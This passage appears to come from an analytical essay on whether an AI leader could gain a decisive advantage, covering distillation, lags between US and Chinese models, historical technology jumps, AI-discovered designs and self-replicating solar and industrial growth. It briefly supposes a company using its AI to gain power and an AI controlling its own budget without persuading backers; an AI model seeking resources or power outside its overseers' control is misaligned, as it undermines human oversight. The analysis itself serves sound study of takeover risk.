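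Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up. The Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Anthropic's Claude models, while about 4 billion were enough to pass on many of the abilities of one well-known reasoning model. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. However, followers can't distil a model that its developer keeps to itself.

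Kokotajlo notes in his review that a project that keeps its innovations private loses income, and that projects that sell theirs may then overtake it. But a known leader attracts investors and talented staff, and large companies often lobby for rules that slow their competitors. Rivals could also form a coalition. Kokotajlo argued in his original essay that this would be difficult in AI because progress depends on rare, gifted people talking face to face. That argument is weaker if computing power matters most, as Epoch AI believes, since a coalition could combine its chips more easily than its researchers.

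### How long leads between AI developers last

Most recent estimates put the leading American companies four to ten months ahead of their followers. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Some researchers instead measure the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which include many of the strongest Chinese models.

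The measured lag depends heavily on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) examined a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model was about two months behind the American frontier, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished. Similarly, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer figures are probably more accurate.

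The most direct evidence on whether lags shrink as progress speeds up comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the second era, which began with o1 in September 2024, and 4.8 months in the third, which began with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. They find that the time has halved with each era, which implies about 17 months for the first.

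Over the same three eras, the average time between new models from the leading companies fell from 213 days to 120 and then to 51. Dividing the followers' lag by this interval puts them about 2.4 releases behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. The lag fell by more than two thirds in months but hardly changed in releases, which is very close to what Kokotajlo's correction predicts when ideas spread freely. However, these are only three data points, and releases aren't a constant unit of progress, since a company that releases models more often may improve each one by less.

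Other measurements show a less consistent pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and a hacking lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. By Epoch AI's measure, frontier progress became almost twice as fast from April 2024. If lags always shrank in proportion as progress sped up, these lags should be falling more clearly.

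*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "lag": how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and how long the follower will take to get to where the leader is now. Nearly all published estimates look backward, because looking forward requires a forecast. The forward-looking lag is the one that matters in a conflict, and it is longer than the backward-looking lag whenever the leader has just made a jump that the follower can't quickly repeat.

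The pseudonymous author estimates that Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the backward-looking measure. Anthropic had released a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, to selected users in April. Extending the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies suggested they would need almost nine months from that release to match it. A joint British and American test also found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

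Comparing release dates can also understate a lead. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it, and nobody outside the company could begin to copy the model until then. A company that wanted to use its AI to gain power wouldn't have to release it at all.

For the same reason, today's lags may be a poor guide to a contest in which the leader keeps everything secret. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. If much of their progress comes from American models, cutting off access would lengthen the lag. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much espionage contributes. The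 leader could also pull away by using its best models to speed up its own research. In April, Epoch AI judged this speedup perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

All these figures are for AI models, not the machines the models might design. A company could be seven months ahead in AI and still have no weapon that its rivals lack. But if its AI designs weapons much faster than theirs does, a seven-month lead in AI could become a lead in weapons that rivals would need several years to close at their own pace.

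Kokotajlo's rule is that a lead must be worth 30 years of industrial-era progress. A seven-month lead would be enough only if progress became about 50 times faster and the lead did not shrink. If the lead shrank in proportion to the speedup, it would be about four days.

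## The case that superhuman designers would jump to new S-curves

As long as both sides keep improving the same technology, a rival who is only four days behind will soon have the same machines. But if one side moves to a working principle with a higher limit, the other can perfect its old machines and still lose. Solar manufacturers made this kind of jump when they stacked perovskite on silicon. Human engineers already make such jumps, so the claim about superhuman designers must be that they would make them sooner or find ones that people would miss.

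### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known defender of the view that a new paradigm arrives whenever an old one stalls. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts that every technology follows an S-curve and flattens out, but argues that successive S-curves together produce exponential growth.

Computing is the main example. Kurzweil compared the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines, starting with the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. Relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits followed, and speed per $1,000 kept rising through all four changes. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected manufacturers to run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019, after which three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes,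 would take over. Manufacturers now stack circuits in layers, but still make them from silicon.

Four successful handovers in one industry don't guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil explains the pattern by saying that each generation of tools helps people design the next, and that success attracts more money. That is a good reason to think people will look for a successor, but it doesn't show that one exists. Building height is a counterexample. The Egyptians went from a 62.5-metre pyramid to a 146.5-metre one in about a century. According to Grace (2020), nobody then built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, and nothing was more than 20% taller than the pyramid until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

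Every new curve also has its own limit. Kurzweil agrees, and expects the limits on how much computation matter and energy can support to become an issue within a couple of centuries. Jumping to a new curve helps only where the current paradigm's limit is well below the physical limit, so it would do little for electric motors, whose efficiency is already close to the physical limit.

### Why a better designer might switch sooner

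A new technology is usually worse than the old one at first, which gives engineers a good reason to stay with the old one. Suppose an old technology has reached 90% of its limit. A new one has a limit three times as high but starts at a sixth of the old one's current performance. Both follow the logistic curve with k = 0.22, and each gets one unit of effort a year. The new technology stays behind for about ten years. After twenty, it is 2.4 times as good as the old one.

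A company that compares only today's products will stick with the old technology. A company that knows the new technology has a higher limit might switch, but it needs investors who will accept ten years of inferior products. A designer who completes design cycles ten times faster needs only one year, and a designer who can calculate the new limit in advance knows whether the wait is worthwhile. These abilities help only after someone has thought of the principle behind the new technology.

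The economist W. Brian Arthur has looked closely at how people do that. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, calls the central idea of a technology its base principle, meaning the use of some natural effect for a purpose. Radio waves bounce off metal whether or not anyone cares, and radar's base principle is to use those reflections to find distant objects. A technology counts as radically new if it achieves its purpose by a different base principle from the one people used before. By this test the jet engine was an invention, while Watt's steam engine was an improvement on Newcomen's, since it added a separate condenser but worked on the same principle. (As Arthur notes, Watt's engine also shows that an improvement can matter more economically than an invention.)

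Arthur finds that inventors almost always borrow their principles from other devices, from theory or from a colleague's remark. The physicists John Randall and Harry Boot designed the cavity magnetron, which made powerful microwave radar possible, by combining the best features of two existing electron tubes. One of them had recently come across a translation of Heinrich Hertz's nineteenth-century work. This suggests that superhuman designers could be good at finding new principles, because an AI that has read the whole technical literature has far more to borrow from than any engineer.

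But Arthur also finds that the idea is often a small part of the work. Many physicists knew by the late 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could release enormous energy. To make a bomb, the Manhattan Project had to separate two nearly identical forms of uranium, and one unit of its gaseous diffusion equipment could enrich the material by a factor of 1.0043 at best. Getting from natural uranium to 90% purity takes roughly 1,700 such steps, even if every unit is perfect. The gas also ate through the pump seals, so engineers needed seals made of a new plastic, Teflon. A better designer would also help with such problems, but many of them appear only when somebody runs the equipment.

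### When theory gets there first

Theory can sometimes show in advance that a technology will fail. The historian Edward Constant called this a presumptive anomaly in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). The existing technology still works, but science implies either that it will do badly under some future conditions or that a radically different system would do much better.

Constant's main example was the move from the piston engine to the jet. In the 1920s, aircraft designers realised that planes could fly faster in the thin air at high altitude. Piston engines struggled to get enough oxygen there, even with superchargers, and propellers had less air to push against. Yet the piston engine was still improving quickly. Meher-Homji's *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* reports that its power grew tenfold between 1925 and 1945, from under 350 horsepower to over 3,500.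 Designers who waited for that S-curve to flatten would have waited too long. By 1935, the British engineer Frank Whittle was already telling an investor that piston engines were "exhausted".

The first serious calculation, however, had favored propellers. In the early 1920s the US government asked Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the Bureau of Standards, whether jets could compete. He found in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* that a jet flying at 250 miles per hour would need about four times as much fuel as a propeller for the same useful power, and that its machinery would be heavier and much more complicated.

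The arithmetic was fine, but it applied to slow aircraft and a particular kind of jet. If a jet leaves the engine at speed u and the aircraft flies at speed v, the share of the jet's energy that goes into pushing the aircraft is approximately

2 / (1 + u/v)

When a jet's exhaust leaves at 1,500 miles per hour, 29% of its energy goes into moving the aircraft at a flying speed of 250 miles per hour, and 50% at 500. Buckingham knew that jets did better at higher speeds, but he was judging them at the speeds expected at the time.

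Buckingham also assumed that a piston engine would drive the compressor. Compressors driven by turbines were lighter, but they couldn't reach a pressure ratio of 7 to 1, and Buckingham considered anything lower useless. Whittle also had a piston engine in mind at first, but in 1929 he thought of driving the compressor with a turbine in the engine's own exhaust. The resulting design had a target pressure ratio of only 4 to 1, well below Buckingham's minimum.

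So theory supported the jet only after somebody had found the right version to analyse. This strengthens the case that superhuman designers would jump to new S-curves, since they could presumably work through many more versions before giving up on a principle. It is also a reason to be cautious about paradigm limits, because a calculation that appears to rule out a whole family of machines may rule out only the version analysed.

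Rockets are a cleaner case. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels such as hydrogen and oxygen could get a rocket to the speeds needed for space travel, while gunpowder couldn't. Epoch AI points out that this was 41 years before the first rocket reached space. The calculation rests on the equation

v = u ln(M/m)

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of its exhaust, and M and m are its mass with and without fuel. Orbit requires about 8 kilometres per second, ignoring gravity and air resistance on the way up. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a rocket needs a launch mass of about 6 tonnes for every tonne that remains when the fuel runs out. With gunpowder, generously assuming an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second, it needs about 3,000 tonnes.

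Epoch AI warns that it chose this example to make a point, and that a full record of such predictions might look much worse. The example also shows only that people can use theory to identify a better paradigm decades early, not that anyone could have built it then.

### What the delays consisted of

Whittle applied for his first jet propulsion patent in January 1930, and British squadrons received their first jets in July 1944. *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982) gives dates for the steps within those fourteen and a half years.

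| Stage | Time taken | What held it up |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application to founding of a company, March 1936 | 6 years 2 months | No backers |
| Company to first running engine, April 1937 | 1 year 1 month | Little money, no equipment for testing parts separately |
| Running engine to first flight, May 1941 | 4 years 1 month | Little money until 1939, engine failures |
| First flight to squadrons, July 1944 | 3 years 2 months | Turbine blades, unreliable early production engines |

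By 1935 Hans von Ohain in Germany and Vladimir Pavlecka in the United States had independently reached the same conclusion as Whittle, but all three needed somebody to believe them. Engineers at MIT and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney agreed unanimously that Pavlecka's engine wouldn't work and would be useless if it did. Britain's Air Ministry decided that Whittle's would never have military value. Von Ohain found an enthusiastic aircraft builder, Ernst Heinkel, and had a demonstration engine running in eleven months with three assistants and $20,000. Heinkel flew a jet in August 1939, nearly two years before the British did.

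The six years without backers were therefore partly a failure of insight among the people with the money. A superhuman designer might have persuaded them with better calculations. It might equally have failed, as Pavlecka did despite being right. An AI that controls its own budget doesn't need to persuade backers.

Much of the rest was engineering that no one could finish by thought alone. Meher-Homji lists what Whittle had to achieve: a pressure ratio of 4 to 1 when compressors of the time reached 2.5, a rise in compressor efficiency from 65% to 80%, and combustion ten times as intense as in the best boilers. Compressor efficiency matters because the turbine has to drive the compressor before any power is left for thrust. Suppose a perfect compressor would need 100 units of work and the turbine can supply 140. At 65% efficiency the compressor needs 154 units, and the engine won't run. At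 80% it needs 125, which leaves 15 for thrust. Inefficient compression is probably why John Barber's gas turbine, patented in 1791 with much the same cycle as a modern one, came to nothing.

Metals were another obstacle. Turbine blades did not last more than 25 hours until new alloys became available in mid-1942. Germany was short of nickel, chromium and cobalt, so engineers at Junkers designed an engine with no nickel or cobalt. Its combustion chamber wore out after 25 to 50 hours of flying, but the engine took only 700 hours of labour to build, compared with more than 3,000 for a conventional engine. Clever design can partly make up for poor materials, and in this case it was enough to get the engine into combat.

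A superhuman designer with a willing sponsor in 1930 could perhaps have halved the fourteen years. It probably could not have cut them to months with the alloys and test equipment of the time, unless it was also much better at inventing alloys. The delay to rockets divides up in a similar way. The German army began funding liquid-fuelled rockets in 1932, 29 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, and its V-2 reached space 12 years later. No rocket reached orbit, the subject of the calculation, until 1957.

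In purely theoretical work, missing insight can account for nearly all of the delay. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how the physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, by proposing that objects shrink as they move through it. Albert Einstein dropped the ether and started from two simple principles. Both theories initially explained the known experiments about equally well, so physicists had lacked a different way of thinking, which required no new materials. Software is closer to this case than jet engines are.

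### How often technologies have jumped

If new paradigms matter as much as Kurzweil thinks, some of them should appear in the historical record as sudden gains. The research group AI Impacts looked for such gains in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors.

The researchers behind AI Impacts (2019) started with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many from people who answered public requests, and investigated promising ones for which they could find data. This was not a random sample, so the resulting frequencies are best treated as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

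The researchers measured each jump in years of progress. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new machine that reaches 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5 years, so it arrived 95 years early. The researchers counted anything more than 10 years early as a discontinuity and more than 100 years early as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

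They found that 63 events caused 88 discontinuities across 20 of the 38 trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The table lists the cause of each, mostly following Grace's account, and shows whether it passes Arthur's test for a new principle.

| Event | What jumped | Main cause | New principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | First colossal stone building in Egypt | Arguable |
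| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | Its designer wanted an enormous ship | No |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Electric signals replaced ships | Yes |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | A lasting replacement for the first cable, which had failed | Yes, the same one |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Germany wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away | No |
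| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Aircraft finally had enough range | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | A valuable crossing and a new theory of bridge design | No |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | Fission, and enormous spending | Yes |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Rockets finally had enough range | Yes |
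| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | A surprising class of ceramic materials | Arguable |

New principles account for at least half of the events, which is decent support for the idea that the biggest gains come from changing curves. But on average, the large, robust jumps supplied only about 14% of the progress in a trend, and smaller or less clear-cut steps supplied the rest.

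A new principle can also arrive without causing a jump in performance. Airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress, and it came from a British research aircraft in 1956, long after the first jets. The jet engine was clearly a new paradigm, yet its arrival barely changed the trend in speed. Breech-loading rifles helped Prussia beat Austria, but they weren't a discontinuity in firing rate either, because other guns of the time already fired about as fast.

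Some sudden jumps in performance came from technologies that had been improving gradually. The first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the record ocean liner of 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft then improved for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic speed record. By the time their range reached about 1,600 miles, they were already about four times as fast as ships, so the record jumped. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace thinks someone watching trends in rocket speed could have predicted them. A superhuman designer could exploit this pattern by working on a technology that still looks useless because it hasn't crossed some threshold, though rivals could notice the same trend if they were looking.

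Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, going from about twice the power of TNT to about 4,500 times. They weren't clearly ahead in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. *A prior for technological discontinuities* lists eight technologies that the AI Impacts project also examined. A commenter from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found that the paper rated nearly all eight as plausible big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found only three.

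Faster progress often follows a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The superconductor record rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, whoever jumps first gets the initial gain and then a steeper curve, which is worth far more to a fast designer than to a slow one.

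None of this history involves superhuman designers, and it can't show how many better principles people have overlooked. Nobody jumped to a new S-curve for 4,000 years after the pyramids, but that may be because there was nothing better to find, because nobody was looking, or because nobody wanted a taller building. A superhuman designer would have done better only if nobody was looking, or perhaps if people had looked and missed something.

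### Designs found by AI

AI systems have already produced designs that beat human ones, and Arthur's test can separate the improvements from the inventions.

Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals, contain small metal structures that guide electromagnetic waves. Engineers normally start from a library of regular shapes and adjust them over days or weeks. In 2024 Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University trained a neural network to predict how an arbitrary pattern of metal would behave, which let a search program try huge numbers of irregular shapes. The program produces a design in minutes, and some of the patterns look random to a human engineer. The team built and measured working chips, but some of the program's designs don't work, so engineers still have to check them.

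AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite computer programs. An automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Its most famous result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method had needed 49 since 1969, when the mathematician Volker Strassen found a trick for small matrices that also works on large ones. The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when a program splits a large matrix into ever smaller blocks. After ten rounds of splitting, enough for a matrix with about a million rows, the new method needs 19% fewer multiplications.

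Google also uses some of AlphaEvolve's work. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another change made a key part of the training software for its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. When a designer improves one component of a large system, the whole system typically improves much less.

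The most dramatic gain is in the design of gravitational-wave detectors. The American observatory LIGO detects the slight stretching and squeezing of space as these waves pass by sending laser light down two perpendicular arms and comparing the returning beams. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program that searched through arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts. The best arrangements would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space that they could with Voyager, a human design for a future LIGO upgrade. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, they could detect sources up to about 3.7 times as far away. These results come from simulations, and nobody has built one of the detectors.

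| Design | Human baseline | Gain | Built? | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-frequency chips | Regular shapes, adjusted over days or weeks | Designs in minutes, from a much wider range of shapes | Yes | Old |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication | 49 multiplications | 48 multiplications | Software, usable at once | Old |
| AlphaEvolve's data-centre rule | Google's previous rule | 0.7% of computing capacity | In use | Old |
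| Gravitational-wave detectors | Voyager, a planned upgrade | Up to 50 times the observable volume | No, simulated | Old for the detector, some new ideas within it |

The last entry is less clear-cut than the others because Arthur's test depends on where one draws the boundary of a technology. A technology consists of parts that are themselves technologies, so a new principle in one part is an invention for that part and an improvement for the whole. The jet engine was a new kind of engine, but jet aeroplanes still fly on wings. Krenn and colleagues report that their best designs contain physical ideas that were new to the field, but every design still measures the stretching of space with laser light.

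On this evidence AI is very good at refining existing technologies, and the argument that it would jump to new curves remains mostly a prediction. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, both because AI has improved enormously since these projects and because people had fixed the paradigm before each search began. The Princeton program could choose only patterns of metal on a chip, and AlphaEvolve could improve only what its automatic test measured. The program that designed the detectors was limited to lasers and mirrors, so it could never have suggested timing the signals from distant pulsars, which is another way astronomers look for gravitational waves. A general AI system that can read the physics literature and choose its own approach doesn't have that restriction.

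## The case that near-limit parts still allow far better systems

A designer who finds no new principle can still rearrange existing parts. People who make this argument accept that every part has a limit, but they don't think those limits constrain the whole machine in the same way. A perfect electric motor would be only 1.11 times as good as today's, but a machine that uses motors might still improve tenfold if its designer finds a way to need less from them.

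The management scholars Henderson and Clark named this kind of change in *Architectural Innovation* (1990). An innovation is architectural if it changes how a product's components fit together but keeps the core idea behind each one. For a company that makes ceiling fans, a better blade is an ordinary improvement, while central air conditioning is a radical change because it needs compressors and refrigerants. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because it still has a blade, a motor and a control, but they are smaller and sit together in the room, so size, weight and airflow affect one another in new ways.

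In the mid-1950s, engineers at the American company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio from parts that RCA understood well. RCA considered it inferior and did little with it. Sony then entered the American market with small transistor radios, using technology licensed from RCA, and RCA struggled to match them. A company can therefore lose to a rival whose parts are no better than its own. But the radios' sales don't show that they performed better.

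Henderson and Clark's main case study covers the machines that print circuits onto chips by shining light through a patterned mask. It is also mostly about sales and market leadership, but it includes some performance figures. Over about 25 years, the smallest feature these machines could print shrank from 15 or 20 thousandths of a millimetre to less than half a thousandth, at least a thirtyfold improvement, while the core ideas stayed the same. The layout changed four times, and each time a new company took the lead. Light sources and alignment systems also improved, so the layout changes account for only part of the improvement.

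One of those changes made the smallest printable feature larger. The original machines pressed the mask against the silicon wafer, which could damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. In 1973 a new type of machine held the two slightly apart. The gap blurred the pattern, but more of the wafers were usable.

Established companies tend to miss such changes because they organise themselves around the old layout. A fan maker has a blade group and a motor group, and the two groups discuss whatever mattered in the last design. Established aircraft makers knew they would have to master the jet engine but didn't realise how much it would change the rest of the aeroplane, and this helped Boeing overtake them. An AI that designs the whole product at once might avoid this mistake.

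An AI designer might also inherit the blind spots in human engineers' methods. In the 1970s one carmaker's engineers used their usual methods to design a hood in a new, stronger steel, and in tests it vibrated along with the engine. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, but nobody quite knew why. An AI that learned engineering from the company's manuals could easily have designed the same hood.

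### What perfect parts would add

Suppose a machine passes energy through six stages in series, each 90% efficient. It delivers 0.9^6, or 53%, of the energy that goes in. If engineers raise every stage to 95%, it delivers 74%, which is 38% more than before. If they make every stage perfect, it delivers 1.9 times the original amount.

More generally, if a machine has n stages in series, each with efficiency η, perfecting them all would improve it by a factor of 1/η^n. At 90% per stage, a tenfold improvement would require about 22 stages. So small improvements compound, but in most machines the total gain isn't dramatic. To gain more, the designer has to change what the system is optimised for, or reduce what the last stage needs. In the six-stage machine, each unit of energy that the user no longer needs saves 1.9 units of input.

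*Negawatts for Fabs* (2017), a presentation by the American energy institute RMI, describes a system of pumps and motors, machines that Vinding cites as having little room left to improve. Engineers redesigned a supposedly optimised industrial pumping loop and cut its power from 95 horsepower to 7 without new technology. One of their two changes was to use wide pipes and small pumps instead of narrow pipes and large pumps. The new loop also cost less to build.

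If the original pump and motor were each 90% efficient, perfecting both would have saved only 18 of the 95 horsepower, while the redesign saved 88. At a given flow, friction losses in a pipe fall roughly with the fifth power of its diameter, so a pipe 1.7 times as wide wastes about a fourteenth as much energy. Narrow pipes are cheaper, so a buyer who doesn't also pay for the pumps will tend to choose them.

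Estimates of how much energy the whole world could save are less impressive than they look. *Reducing energy demand* (Cullen, Allwood and Borgstein, 2011) found that people could avoid 73% of their energy use, according to New Scientist's *Efficiency could cut world energy use over 70 per cent* (2011). The same energy could then go 3.7 times as far. The energy analyst Amory Lovins quotes a higher figure, about 85%, in *Integrative Design for Radical Energy Efficiency*. But the 73% assumes thick insulation in every wall, lids on saucepans and cars that weigh no more than 300 kilograms. Saucepan lids don't require a superhuman designer, and a 300-kilogram car is not the same product as the one it replaces.

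The gravitational-wave detectors from the last section allow a cleaner measurement. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* first tuned more than 50 settings of Voyager, the human design, for each range of frequencies. Its program then rearranged the parts under similar limits on mirrors, laser power and losses, so any design that beat the tuned Voyager had to have a better layout. The best new layouts were 2.2 to 5.3 times as sensitive, depending on the range, though only at their best frequencies. The best one for observing supernovae was 4 times as sensitive at its peak and 1.6 times on average.

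Rearranging parts can thus improve a system severalfold, and occasionally more than tenfold. Whether it can achieve much larger gains depends on how badly the existing arrangement suits the new purpose.

### A solar panel that lasts one year

The solar power system mentioned earlier, by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has to produce the energy to build a copy of itself as quickly as possible. Today's panels are very badly suited to that purpose.

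The relevant measure is *energy payback time*, the time a system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the energy goes into making more panels, and nothing else is scarce, the number of panels grows at a rate of 1/T, where T is the payback time. The number doubles every 0.69T, which is about a week in this example.

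Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Most of the material in a panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, which makes sense when the economy grows slowly. But if the energy supply doubles every two months, it will be 64 times larger after a year, and a panel still working by then will add little to the total. Binder therefore designed every component to last one year.

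The resulting panel is a thin plastic film that a machine rolls out over the ground and staples down. It contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, which is enough to absorb nearly all the light they can use. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth as much as the same area of an ordinary glass panel.

That square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. A sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panel converts 25% of this, and a fifth of that is lost to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. The panel therefore generates as much energy as it took to make in 28 hours. The best silicon cells already convert more than 25% of sunlight, so the improvement comes almost entirely from using less material.

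A useful power system must also supply electricity at night and deliver it to distant factories. The table shows the payback time for versions with batteries, broken down by where the energy goes.

| Length of transmission line | Panels | Cables, converters and towers | Batteries | Total payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 days | 0.8 days | 1.9 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km | 1.8 days | 6.6 days | 2.0 days | 10.4 days |
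| 3,000 km | 2.3 days | 23.8 days | 2.2 days | 28.4 days |

Binder's main version, with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line, pays back in about 10 days, some 35 times faster than present installations, even though several of its parts are worse than those already on the market. Its iron-air batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage. Its voltage converters use ordinary silicon because silicon carbide, though better, grows too slowly, and so they need a core 2.7 times as heavy.

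The parts also affect one another. Without batteries, the transmission line has to carry the surge of power at noon and needs about 2.5 times as much metal. Leaving out the batteries shortens the payback time from 4.3 days to 1.7 when there is no line, but lengthens it to 12.3 days with a 1,000-kilometre line. A designer who optimised the batteries and the line separately could easily get this wrong.

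Thermodynamics would allow the energy needed to make the materials to fall by only about another factor of three, so the redesign gains far more than perfect manufacturing could add to it. But the gain is in how quickly the system returns energy. A panel that recovers the energy used to make it in one year and lasts 25 years returns 25 times that energy. Binder's system returns about 35 times the energy used to make it before it wears out. If speed doesn't matter, the two are roughly comparable, and the longer-lasting panel is probably preferable because it doesn't have to be replaced every year.

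### Factories, delays and missing technologies

These payback times leave out the energy needed to build the factories. An aluminium smelter normally spreads the energy of its own construction over decades of production. If the economy grows at a rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so faster growth leaves less output to spread that energy over. For the version with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line, the payback time in days becomes

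T = 10.4 + 154g

Here g is the growth rate per day, and Binder gets the 154 by adding up estimates for 36 manufacturing processes. Growth can't be faster than 1/T, and solving for g gives a maximum of about 5.4% a day. At that rate, the system doubles in 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

Binder also calculated versions without batteries and without the long line. With factories and delays included, their doubling times range from about 9 to 23 days. They stay within about a month even if every link in the supply chain loses 12 days to transport and waiting. Today's factories are heavier than those in the design, and using them would raise the 13-day figure to 32 days.

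The result is fairly robust to errors in any single number, because the energy goes into many different materials, but less robust to a component that doesn't work. Manufacturers don't yet make perovskite tandem cells at the necessary scale, and engineers have run the catalyst in the batteries for hundreds of hours, not a year. At about 100 terawatts, five to six times humanity's present power use, the system would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine, although seawater contains plenty of iodine and a different perovskite could avoid caesium. Nobody has built the system, so nobody knows how well the film would withstand hail.

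The bigger problem is that an economy needs more than energy. In Binder's model of an automated economy that still uses fossil fuels, free energy would shorten the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. An economy that depends on today's solar panels would take about 17 months to double, so better solar power would matter more there. Binder doesn't expect mining or smelting to slow growth much, but considers it plausible that chips, robots and vehicles would, because their supply chains are long and complicated. A 35-fold improvement in one sector could therefore improve the whole economy by much less.

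### More machines instead of better ones

An automated economy could also grow quickly without any new designs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do human work, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost, and that no other technology improves. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

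Building twice as many factories today would achieve little, because nobody would be available to work in them. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, owners could reinvest nearly everything.

Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* estimates the resulting growth using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment each industry owns. It calculates which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest. The estimated doubling time is 1.2 years if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. If half the output goes to people instead of new machines, doubling takes about 20 months.

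Those growth rates are for an economy that already consists mostly of mines, factories and robots. Binder expects the change from today's economy to be slower, with total production taking several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which calls itself a rough research note, describes a similar process in three stages:

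1. **AI directs human workers.** Better instructions make each worker about twice as productive, better management makes companies about three times as productive, and people who have lost office jobs double the number of manual workers. Together these might increase physical output about tenfold.
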